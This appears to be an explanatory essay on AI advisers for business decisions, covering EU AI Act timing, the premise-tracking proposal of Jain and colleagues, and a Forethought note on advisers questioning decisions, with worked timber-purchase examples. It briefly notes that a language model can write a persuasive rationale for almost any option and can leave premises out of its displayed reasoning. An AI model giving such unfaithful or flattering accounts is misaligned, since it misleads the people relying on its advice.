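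Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. A National Law Review article from July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and was originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, so organisations shouldn't assume the postponement covers it.

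### When a rationale matters more than a number

Some decision-makers want a rationale they can defend afterwards more than they want a probability. There is a good argument for this when a decision happens only once. The furniture maker deciding whether to buy a sawmill will never have a log of 100 similar purchases. Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, argue that outcomes are an unreliable guide to the quality of such decisions. They would judge a decision by the premises and evidence behind it at the time.

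The firm could write down its main premises before buying the sawmill and mark each as established or only suggested by the evidence. If it keeps a dated copy, nobody can later present a lucky guess as sound reasoning. It can also check whether the premises it marked as only suggested were the ones that turned out to be false.

However, a language model can write a defensible rationale for almost any option, and keeping a dated copy of that rationale doesn't make it faithful. For monthly timber orders, the firm can eventually test the probabilities against outcomes, so they deserve more weight than a persuasive argument. For the sawmill purchase, the argument's premises matter more, but the firm still needs some idea of how likely they are to be wrong before deciding whether it is worth the risk.

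### Settling the premises before acting

Jain and colleagues propose that an AI adviser should identify the premises that determine its recommendation and help the user settle them before acting. Their system would work as follows:

1. Software outside the language model keeps a list of premises and the evidence for each, and marks them as draft, contested, committed or rejected.
2. When a decision depends on an unsettled premise, the user sees that premise, the conflicting evidence, what would change if the premise were false, and one or two ways to resolve it.
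3. The software blocks the action until the user has accepted every premise it depends on. The user can override the block, but the software records the risk.

In one example, a teacher plans to move a student on to harder physics because he scored 85% on practice questions, above the target of 80%. But the student can't explain Newton's third law or apply it to swimming. The plan depends on the premise that a high practice score shows understanding, so the adviser suggests a short test in which the student explains the idea.

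The manager's better report assumes that B can transport the timber. Suppose there is a 5% chance that B's only driver has quit, and that if so, the chance of late delivery is 60% rather than about 13%. Ordering from B would then cost $62,000 on average, compared with $20,000 for A with reserve stock. A phone call that revealed the problem would save $42,000, so making the call is worth 5% × $42,000 = $2,100 on average. The price difference matters much less, because B would still be the better choice if it charged $2,000 more than its quote.

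The proposal would direct the manager's attention to the driver, so she wouldn't have to read a long argument. But if the model lists the premises, it can leave out whatever it left out of its displayed reasoning. Jain and colleagues haven't tested the system. They predict that users would decide faster without worse outcomes, and would accept bad advice or overrule good advice less often. An experiment could prove these predictions wrong.

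### Questioning the decision itself

An adviser could also ask whether the user is making the right decision in the first place. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) suggests that when the stakes are high, AI should ask whether the user needs more options, more information or other people's views. The author wrote several scenarios and compared the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice the author hoped for. The models often went straight to a detailed analysis, even when it was possible to tell that important context was missing.

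In one scenario, an OpenAI executive is about to meet several teams that all want more computing power. In the author's ideal reply, the AI asks whether such an important decision should depend on who argues best in a meeting. The executive says there is no time for a longer process, and the AI then recommends how to divide the computing power.

The note came from a few days of exploratory work. It offers the author's judgement of what makes advice good, not evidence that people decide better with such advice. The author recognises that constant questioning would be annoying, and proposes judging a question by whether the user would thank the AI for it, either at once or in hindsight.

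The manager probably wouldn't want a discussion of her decision process every month. But if the model's reply included the question "Does the whole order have to arrive by 1 March?", she might realise that the first week's production needs only a quarter of the timber. She could then order that quarter early, an option missing from even the better report.
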